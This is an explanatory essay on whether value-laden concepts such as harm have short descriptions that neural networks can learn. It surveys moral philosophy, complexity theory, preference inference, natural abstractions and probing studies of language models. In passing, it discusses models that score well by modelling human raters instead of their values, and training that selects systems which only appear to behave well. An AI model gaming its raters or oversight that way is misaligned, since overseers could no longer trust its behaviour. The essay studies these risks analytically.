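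The shared element need not be one feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common and are related only by overlapping similarities. One game may share feature F₁ with a second, the second may share F₂ with a third, and the third F₃ with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four still share the property of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Tsu distinguishes this from the trivial property of being on a list of these four games. The distinction matters for learning because the rule about features can apply to new games without getting longer, whereas a list needs an entry for each new game and doesn't help anyone recognise the next one.

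Jay Garfield is a particularist, someone who denies that any set of principles captures morality. He objects that people, with their limited minds, could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, yet hardly anyone has even tried to state one for "game". Image networks weaken this objection, since they recognise trees by patterns that nobody has written down either.

Jonathan Dancy appeals to Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. On Rosch's theory, we learn the features of typical members instead of features that all members share. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests a similar answer, in which using "bird" competently includes knowing that birds fly and knowing when to drop that assumption. Both accounts are plausible and count against a definition that covers every case. But a program could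 store a typical bird and a measure of distance from it, or a default with a list of exceptions, and either program might be short. Tsu's example of jade also has a very short rule, "jadeite or nephrite", even though the two differ in chemistry and structure.

McDowell instead places the pattern in the people who use the word. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, which a Chinese observer would recognise as filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance several times, notice what the performances have in common, and still have no idea why they count as piety, because he doesn't share the interests and feelings of the people who use the word. If McDowell is right, a learner can extend the category to new cases once it can represent those interests and feelings. There could still be a short rule in a suitable vocabulary.

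### Is shapelessness special to values?

Later defenders of shapelessness developed the point about outsiders. Simon Kirchin imagines a young child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, but it may be kind if the reason is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate may be kinder after all. Further facts could keep reversing the verdict indefinitely, so our concept of kindness may "outrun" any neutral description of kind acts. Debbie Roberts thinks it implausible that an outsider could learn to mimic how insiders use a concept without engaging with their evaluations. In *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), Roberts also argues that anyone who denies that thick concepts reduce to simpler components is committed to shapelessness.

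In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen (2014) finds no direct argument for the thesis in this literature. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is Kirchin's claim that, for all we know, evaluative concepts are shapeless. Väyrynen adds that outrunning isn't peculiar to values. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms. People who don't understand "painful" also seem unable to describe what it applies to, and biologists' terms for bodily structures may not correspond to any one pattern of genes or cells.

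Neural networks recognise horses very well even though "horse" has no definition in other terms, so the lack of one can't be what makes a category hard to learn. Väyrynen's comparison doesn't show that "cruel" is as easy to learn as "horse", though, because cruel acts such as kicking a dog and not inviting someone to a party lack the many visible similarities that horses share.

### A small network trained on moral cases

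When critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy suggested that neural networks might provide the answer. Guarini, a philosopher who works with small networks, examined the suggestion in a 2013 paper. The paper's network has eight input units, 24 internal units and one output, which should be 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. It receives each case one phrase at a time, and another 24 units carry the internal state from one phrase to the next. Every case involves two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. The rest of the vocabulary consists of six possible motives and eight possible consequences.

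Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The labels followed a moral view on which people may allow someone to die to escape a burden imposed on them, but may not kill to escape it. The training set contained four cases of each kind. The network then classified all 33 test cases of each kind as that view would.

Guarini tested what the network had learned by giving it fragments of cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. It classified a fragment as permissible when a meaningless input replaced the verb and the only information was that someone gained freedom from an imposed burden. Inside the network, killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case in one direction, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it in the other. Guarini concludes that the network uses contributory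 standards, in which each feature counts consistently for or against an act, although how much it counts can vary with the other features present. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard of limited length and complexity "surveyable".

Guarini also argues that the most extreme form of particularism can't explain learning. If killing had no tendency to count for or against an act until we knew the whole case, a learner would have to store a separate verdict for each combination of features, as in a lookup table, and would have nothing to apply to a new case. This supports the Canberra philosophers' claim that successful generalisation requires some regularity, although the regularity can have exceptions and interactions that a definition would miss.

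The experiment is weak evidence that moral boundaries are simple, because Guarini chose inputs that already encoded morally relevant features, including motives such as revenge and consequences such as the suffering of innocents. The network only had to combine a handful of these features, and a short rule was enough to do that. It never had to recognise revenge in a video of two people fighting.

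### Short in which vocabulary?

Conditional complexity is a precise way to express this dependence on vocabulary. K(f | V) is the length of the shortest program that computes the category f when it can use a vocabulary V free of charge. An inequality relates it to K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f:

K(f) ≤ K(V) + K(f | V) + c

One way to state f from scratch is to describe V and then describe f in terms of V. The small constant c accounts for the extra bits needed to join the two programs. Suppose a vocabulary of human concerns takes a million bits to describe, and "important side effect" takes another 100 once the vocabulary is available. The category might then take about a million bits to describe in the language of physics, but only 100 for a learner that already has the vocabulary.

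The complexity argument concerns K(f | V), the length of the shortest description of f given a vocabulary V, when V contains only neutral facts. McDowell's answer suggests that this length may fall sharply once V includes a community's interests and feelings. These positions are compatible, but they leave open what vocabulary a particular learner has and where it came from. The origin matters because a million bits of human concerns still count toward the total a network has to learn, even if it acquired them earlier.

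Defenders of the complexity argument make the stronger and less plausible claim that "important" would require a long rule even for an AI with an excellent predictive model of the world. Such a model would have to predict people as well. Whether a change in mood will upset a patient is a factual question, and a model that predicts patients well must be able to answer it. For that model, "changes that this patient would mind" could be a short rule. The rule would still be long for a model that predicts thyroid levels precisely but represents people only as bodies. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports earlier findings that language models encode moral content early in pretraining and across nearly all their layers, but these findings don't establish whether pretraining supplies the right vocabulary.

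A short rule can also be impractical to apply. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) describes a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where you can't predict how a combination will taste from its parts. "Choose the best-tasting salad" is a short instruction, but there are 2³⁰ − 1 (about 1.07 billion) possible salads, and judging one per second would take 34 years. Stenseke finds similar obstacles in most of the problems that ethical theories pose. "Avoid every change that the patient would mind after considering all its consequences" is impractical for the same reason, so a network could at best learn to approximate it.

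Another difficulty with rules that refer to people's reactions is that those reactions can be mistaken. A patient may not object to a drug because she hasn't noticed that it is damaging her memory, and a rule that copies her reaction would repeat her mistake. To avoid this, a learner has to distinguish what she wants from the errors she makes in pursuing it.

### Preferences and mistakes

Simplicity alone can't make that distinction, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the goals behind it. They describe a person by three things. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns wants into behaviour, and includes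 all the person's biases and lapses. The policy π is the resulting behaviour, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R) that produces the right behaviour:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows a person's policy, π, perfectly, so further observation can't help. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So without assumptions about how rational people are, their behaviour is compatible with every possible set of wants.

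Three absurd explanations are among the simplest here, so preferring simple explanations does not weaken this result as it usually weakens results of this kind. The table applies these three explanations, the ordinary one and its reverse to a patient who takes her medicine on most days but skips a dose on Tuesday.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | Why she skipped Tuesday's dose |
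|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences: (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows a fixed set of responses | The responses include skipping it |
| Fully rational: (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does | Always takes the best action | Skipping it was what she wanted |
| Fully anti-rational: (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly what she does | Always takes the worst action | Skipping it was what she wanted least |
| Ordinary: (p, R) | To get well | Sensibly, with lapses | She forgot |
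| Ordinary, reversed: (−p, −R) | To stay ill | Against her own wants, with lapses | A lapse gave her what she wanted |

The planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. Once π is available, constructing both takes only a few instructions. Any explanation must generate π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The three absurd explanations are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length. Reversing a planner and its reward function takes only a couple of minus signs, which cancel, so the ordinary explanation and its reverse also have nearly the same length.

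Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning languages that can express operations such as reversal briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the ordinary explanation is longer than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that an accurate account of human error is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include the size of each such bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and no one has found a simple procedure for working out people's wants from their behaviour.

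Critics of the conjecture reply that a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. Human behaviour is complicated too, and ordinary psychology might be the most compact way to generate it. They add that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but we could also explain them with empty starting conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

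This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, whose length doesn't depend on any claim about psychology. The reversed explanation is nearly the same length as the ordinary one, but even a small difference can matter. Twenty bits is trivial compared with the length of a human policy, yet if each bit halves an explanation's probability, the shorter explanation is about a million times more probable. A learner whose vocabulary happened to make ordinary wants slightly shorter to express than their opposites would therefore strongly prefer the ordinary explanation. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a vocabulary, and the preference would come from the vocabulary, not from simplicity as such.

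### What other data can add

Observing more behaviour doesn't get around the theorem, because π already covers every situation, including what the patient says. If she says on Wednesday that she forgot her medicine, then under the anti-rational explanation this is one more thing she wanted to avoid saying. To treat her statement as evidence about what she wants, an observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and usually report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because observation alone can't justify it.

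Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute doesn't help either, because the planner that ignores all rewards and outputs π runs about as fast as any program for π.

Information about what happens inside the person is more useful. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she will probably lose. These motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Suppose we can read the program Alice follows. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates her chance from his manner and calls if it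 is below one half. We can tell from the program which motive she has, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brain activity has no labels, so an observer would need a further assumption about which activity represents what.

The most important data for value-laden categories are human judgements about wants and errors, which are easy to collect. Almost anyone would say that the patient who skipped a dose had forgotten it and wanted to get well. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely make such judgements and often agree, and infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A network trained on these judgements can learn to predict them like any other regularity. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because training no longer selects explanations by length alone. In terms of conditional complexity, an explanation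 that is long given only π may be short given both π and the way people ordinarily interpret one another.

Those ordinary interpretations are part of human behaviour, so a short program could obtain them by querying π for what people would say this patient wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea and object that the answers are unstable. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument, and even the order of the questions affects how people describe their own values. The program would therefore have to specify whom to ask, in what words and under what conditions.

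This objection shows that the program needs extra bits, but it may not need many. A page of English contains a few thousand bits of information, far fewer than a description of human behaviour. Still, each additional bit halves the probability of the page's instructions, so a learner that relied on simplicity alone would almost never choose them over one of the absurd explanations. Someone would have to supply the instructions, and other people would have to accept them. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the philosophical proposals so far, including John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree, as underdefined and disputed.

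## Does learning to predict people give a network their value concepts?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people write, and people often write about what they want, fear and regret. A model that becomes good at this might learn the concepts needed to express "important side effect" as a short rule. The best-known argument for this is in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay by the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth. "Alignment" here means making an AI system pursue what people value. Wentworth asks whether a network trained only to predict would contain a simple feature for human values, and whether later training would use it.

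### Why prediction alone is not enough

A computer that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they do because of their values, so the simulation must contain the information about those values somewhere. But building a machine that promotes those values would still require a rule for identifying them from the positions of molecules, and that rule could be extremely long. Wentworth calls such a rule an embedding of the values, and considers specifying it harder than building the predictive model.

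A simulation of every molecule in a forest has the same shortcoming, because nothing in it is marked "tree". Yet neural networks trained for prediction often do have a simple feature for trees, such as a single neuron or a combination of a few. This happens across many architectures and datasets, so Wentworth looks for the explanation in the properties of trees.

Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps what matters for predicting distant things and stays much the same whichever distant thing we want to predict. The exact position of a molecule in an oak affects the air around it, but the random motion of other molecules drowns out that effect before it reaches an observer across the field. The oak's height and species still make a difference at that distance. Networks can't track every molecule, so they need such summaries. According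 to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will arrive at the same ones.

### From trees to values

One objection to treating human values as a natural abstraction is that they are a jumble of drives and habits that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that trees also evolved and are just as messy inside, yet the concept "tree" still summarises them well.

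Human values are a property of an object rather than an object like a tree, so Wentworth compares them to a tree's branching pattern. A good summary of a tree contains several fairly separate pieces of information, including how it branches, and a good summary of a human might likewise contain a separate piece for values. In 2020, Wentworth estimated about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

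The weakest step is the assumption that a network represents a person's values separately from how she acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour fits many combinations of wants and ways of acting on them, and a network needs only one that predicts well. It could predict that a patient will skip some doses without separating her wish to get well from her forgetfulness. Separating them might still save space, because the wish also explains why she visits the doctor and the forgetfulness also explains why she misses birthdays. Whether a network separates them therefore depends on how much else it has to predict about her.

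The essay then considers later training on data about what people want, which is only ever a proxy for their values. Human ratings, for instance, also reward answers that merely look good, so a capable learner could get the best score by modelling how the raters behave. Wentworth suggests that a network that already has a feature for values might use it instead, because that is an easy way to score well. If the ratings are noisy enough, the network may never learn that modelling the raters would score slightly better. The data would have to be good enough for training to pick out the feature for values but too poor for the network to learn the rating process, and Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

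Wentworth put the chance that this second step works at 10 to 20 percent, assuming the simple embedding exists. This gave the whole path about a 10 percent chance of working in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth thought it would most likely fail because developers would try many training methods and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which selects for systems that appear to behave well whether or not they do.

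Wentworth was later more cautious, putting at least 85 percent on the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and calling it more uncertain whether values themselves are. (Wentworth recalled the earlier 70 percent as referring to the things people care about, but the 2020 essay attaches it to values.) A network that predicts people well has to represent a patient's mood, her memory and her children. But it could do so without representing how much memory she would give up for a better mood, which also depends on her values. Wentworth's main reason for doubt was that values vary widely between cultures, so one summary may not fit all of them.

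### When a concept must carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one observer's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

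Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once we know Λ, knowing one set of observations doesn't help us predict the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either set alone. If X₁ and X₂ are the molecules in two widely separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, the gas's temperature meets both conditions, because we can work it out from either region and the regions have nothing else in common.

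If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy means that this includes Alice's latent. No other latent has this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure that hers is a function of his only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

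Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two separate years of a woman's life. Her values would be a natural latent only if either year revealed them completely and nothing else connected the years. But a year in which all her friends are healthy may not reveal what she would sacrifice for a dying one, and her habits and memories also connect the years. Coarse facts about her values come closer to being a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two batches of 1,000 tosses of a biased coin. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the same side will almost certainly be more common in both batches, although estimates of the exact bias will differ slightly. Similarly, either year would show that the woman prefers health to illness.

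The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple. If Bob's latent is the complete record of a year, the function that extracts Alice's concept from it may be as complicated as the rule for inferring values from molecules. We still need Wentworth's earlier argument that limited capacity forces networks to summarise before we can conclude that a network has a simple feature for the concept.

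### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in alien concepts, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky replied that finding distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI would not be surprising, since both AIs and humans have to predict an environment that contains electrons. But Yudkowsky expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings.

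Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". People judge how easy a proof is partly by the effort it takes them. An AI with nothing like effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Much of what people value does concern their own internal states, such as pain and delight. By contrast, if a robot's only goal were to reduce the amount of blue in the world, that goal could be stated with almost no reference to the robot.

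Others replied that anything that predicts people has to model those internals, because human effort is part of the environment a network learns about. To predict which chapter of a textbook students will give up on, a network needs something close to the concept "easy for a human to understand", whether or not it has any effort of its own. The same reply can cover values that people haven't worked out yet. People often try to explain what they would want if they thought harder, and mostly fail. Knowing the right answers helps someone predict a class's mistakes in a maths test, and representing what people are trying to express might similarly help a network predict their failed explanations. This analogy assumes that there is a right answer, and critics doubt that even one person's values are coherent enough to supply one in circumstances far from ordinary life.

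About a year and a half after the exchange, Wentworth conceded that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. Wentworth thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for predicting people, but was not confident of this. If so, engineers could use it, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically. Wentworth also suspects that corrigibility isn't reflective after all, and that we may be able to describe it by how agents treat intermediate goals.

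The reply about prediction is convincing for a network that has to summarise people in roughly the way we do, but weaker for a system that predicts them far better than we can. Our concepts might be too crude for such a system, or it might have enough computing power to work from much lower-level descriptions, an exception Wentworth allows for extremely large hardware. Better prediction could therefore bring a network's concepts closer to ours at first and later move them further away.

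### Do different networks learn the same representations?

If natural abstractions exist, networks with different designs and training data should develop similar representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. A review, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), cites evidence that networks develop similar representations despite different architectures, random starting weights, training datasets and objectives.

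Some of the strongest evidence comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, in which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. (Wentworth uses "embedding" differently.) Two models usually represent the same passage with lists that look unrelated. Jha and colleagues trained a translator on embeddings of a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. Its translations had a cosine similarity to the correct embeddings of up to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For some pairs of models, it matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings perfectly. Results were much less consistent on hospital records, which differ from the search questions and Wikipedia answers used in training. The closest match was correct for between 1 and 100 percent of the records, depending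 on the pair of models.

Later studies disagree about how much of the convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks score higher on several standard similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which researchers pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the two networks' representations no longer corresponded, measured how much similarity remained, and used that as the zero point. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on pictures and on text still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

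In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the measures of overall structure also depended on numerical quantities such as distances, so they differed from the measures of close neighbours in two ways at once. The researchers joined all the items in each network's representation into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted how many links two networks shared. More capable networks generally shared more links, so the convergence extends beyond close neighbours. Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the convergence for both neighbours and trees.

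The agreement between image and text networks is also coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test, which measures what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours two networks share. With 1,024 captioned pictures the score was 0.135, or a little over one shared neighbour in ten. With 15 million it fell to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be the only other car in both networks. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the image network may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. Agreement about broad groups, measured by the nearest 1 percent of items, stayed stable as the collection grew. Pairs of text networks and pairs of image networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

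Value-laden categories often separate cases that are otherwise very similar, such as the same operation with and without the patient's consent. Coarse agreement between image and language networks is therefore little evidence that they converge on "harm". The closer agreement among language models is more relevant, but it could also come from the overlapping text they learn from.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that systems develop similar representations where they share constraints such as senses, goals and training data, not because one best representation exists. Networks trained to recognise dog breeds and networks trained to find tumours detect different features, and neither set of features represents the world more accurately. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained image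 networks with untrained ones. The untrained networks shared some structure, but it was very different from what the trained networks shared, so learning matters, as both hypotheses predict.

Language models may also acquire human concepts simply because they learn from what people write. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that this leads them to learn the compressed model of the world that people use. A language model could then acquire "harm" even if harm isn't a natural abstraction, because the text already reflects what people count as harm. This makes it more likely that today's language models have our value concepts, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a system trained mainly on physical measurements.

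### Do networks and people share abstract concepts?

Two networks can classify things in the same way even if people classify them differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that independently trained systems converge on a distinction that people have no adequate words for.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared 21 language models with people on abstract concepts. They asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, using the instructions from an earlier study of people. For "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, internal states and emotion, social life, and word associations. They then tested whether models and people used each category for the same words.

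No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while the correlation between two groups of people would have been about 0.97. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. They relied too much on word associations and mentioned emotions and internal states too rarely. That gap is worrying for value-laden categories, because the extra serotonin is important because of how the patient feels.

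When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked models to rate words directly on dimensions of this kind, the ratings were much closer to people's. The best model's correlation was only about 0.1 below the human level, and larger models did better. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes a similar pattern in Xu and colleagues' study of ratings for about 4,000 words. Models came closest to people on a group of dimensions that includes how pleasant a word's meaning is. They were further off on the senses, and furthest off on bodily movement.

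So the models have much of the relevant information but don't produce it unprompted as people do. Someone's first association with a word is also a poor guide to how they apply it. A doctor who associates "harm" with an oath may still be good at recognising harm. Direct evidence has to come from inside the models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* both report separate internal representations of different moral concepts.

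### Knowing and caring

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made one part of the problem, specifying human values, look easier than expected. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant instead of what they literally typed. Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had often described specifying human values as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the difficulty with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

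Barnett thought GPT-4 could judge outcomes nearly as reliably as an average person when a user described one and asked how good it was. If ordinary training produces a function that anyone can consult in this way, specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested, even if GPT-4 doesn't care about those values. Barnett was not accusing MIRI of having predicted that advanced AI would fail to understand people.

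Yudkowsky replied that predicting human approval had never seemed a hard problem for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that the hard part was making the system care. People, for example, know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, but knowing this doesn't turn them against contraception. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get those values into the system's preferences. Developers have only rough control over what those preferences become, so they are more likely to miss a complicated target than a simple one.

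If Barnett is right, the target may no longer be complicated. "Ask the language model what is good" is a short instruction, even though the model is enormous, so the conditional complexity K(f | V) is small when the vocabulary V includes a language model. A defender of MIRI's view objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short and solves nothing. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

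But the instruction also has to determine what the system does. Being short helps only if training favours it over other short instructions, such as "do whatever earns approval". Wentworth likewise estimates that a simple embedding of values is much more likely to exist than to be used properly in later training.

Several participants questioned whether knowing and caring are so easy to separate in a language model. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own, given that further training reliably changes how it behaves. Another accepted that current models care about what users want, but said the goal had always been for powerful systems to care robustly, without competing aims and even under much stronger optimisation. This participant would be more optimistic if nobody could trick models into breaking their rules, even without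 extra filters on inputs or outputs.

The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. We can check a model's answers against the first by asking people, but nobody has a set of correct answers for the second.

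Soares argued that even people can't directly name goals that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue with all its power, so it isn't enough for a model to match their answers to moral dilemmas. As a test, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. Later writers, having seen how hard it was to name good goals directly, proposed that the machines defer to what people would conclude on reflection. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to come up with that idea.

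Barnett replied that an AI with a limited task, such as curing cancer without harming patients, needs only ordinary human judgement, and that MIRI had described even this as very difficult. Barnett has the better argument for familiar cases, though how well such judgement extends to unfamiliar ones is also disputed. A user can ask a language model whether patients would mind a cancer drug's effect on serotonin more than its effect on thyroid hormone.

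## What has been found when value concepts are looked for inside language models?

A language model can correctly answer a question about harm without having a compact internal feature for harm. Researchers look for such features in the model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes text. Each layer produces a list of these numbers for every token, often several thousand long.

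### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers label a set of texts, for example by whether each one concerns equality, run them through the model and record the activations x at some layer. They then search for weights w and a constant b that make the score

w · x + b

high for texts about equality and low for the rest. The expression w · x means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a text lies. If the probe also scores new texts correctly, the activations contain information about equality in a form that is easy to read out.

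The model may still not use that information. A probe is trained on labels the model isn't given, and among thousands of activation values it can find a pattern that doesn't affect the model's answers. To test for this, researchers use steering, in which they add a multiple of the direction w to the activations x while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αw, and check whether its answers change. In a related method, ablation, they remove the part of the activations along that direction. If the answers stay the same, the model may not use the feature, or it may also hold the same information elsewhere.

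### Ten values in six models

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe that has learned a value from abstract descriptions also detects it in concrete events. They studied six open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models. The ten values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

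For each value, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. The model under study explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 720 of the 800 explanations and kept the most accurate one. The best probe usually came from a middle layer, such as layer 14 of 32 in Llama3-8B, but in Gemma2-9B it came from layer 8 of 42.

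They then applied the probes to the 80 remaining explanations, to 80 to 170 passages per value describing concrete events, and to the models' own reasoning about such events. One passage about curiosity describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, without using the word "curiosity". In all six models and for all three kinds of text, probes scored texts about their own value clearly higher than texts about the other nine. The scores for events agreed well with ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

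For the steering tests, Zhang and colleagues asked the models whether a story was related to a value, or which of two actions they would take. They left out stories on which a model was already nearly certain, so the average probability of a "related" answer started at about 50 percent. Adding the value's direction raised this probability, and subtracting it lowered the probability. For example, Qwen3-8B answered that a story about jewel thieves with flawless teamwork was unrelated to cooperation, but with steering it answered that it was related. Steering also changed which actions the models chose. When a foreign friend brought up a political conflict between their countries, Llama3-8B originally chose to discuss it openly, but under strong steering towards patriotism it chose to change the subject and emphasise its own nation's good points.

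Steering had no significant effect on judgements about the abstract descriptions, which also stayed at an average of about 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. But the models already rated nearly every description as clearly related or clearly unrelated, so steering could change little. The event tests had excluded such clear cases, so the difference in results may come from the choice of texts.

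The labels also limit what we can learn about values from the probes. GPT-4o scored how strongly a word brought a value to mind, not whether anyone in the text acted well. For example, a story about a critic who praises a mediocre novel to help their own career is related to integrity because the critic lacks it. A probe for "integrity" could therefore detect the topic perfectly without distinguishing honest acts from dishonest ones. The instructions also required GPT-4o to use the value's name in every related sentence, so the probes may partly have learned to detect the name itself. Their success with events like the children's discovery suggests they learned more than that. The models do seem to connect descriptions of a value with situations that involve it, and a short rule for a value-laden category would need that connection as part of its vocabulary.

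### Good and bad as a direction

Applying a value-laden category also requires judging whether something is good or bad, and there is evidence that models have an easily accessible direction for this. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. They found that three dimensions captured much of the information in dozens of these scales: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

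Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the lists of numbers that models assign to words before processing them in context. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then measured where 301 words lay along each direction. The correlations between these positions and American survey respondents' ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

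In the Gemma 3 models and others, the three combinations of scales that captured the most variation accounted for between 40 and 55 percent of it, compared with about 11 percent if the 28 scales had been unrelated. In the Gemma models, as in the survey, the combination that captured the most ran from bad to good. Moving a word along one direction also affected the model's judgements on others. For example, when the researchers moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to call it kind. This side effect was larger when the two directions were more closely aligned, and it reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model.

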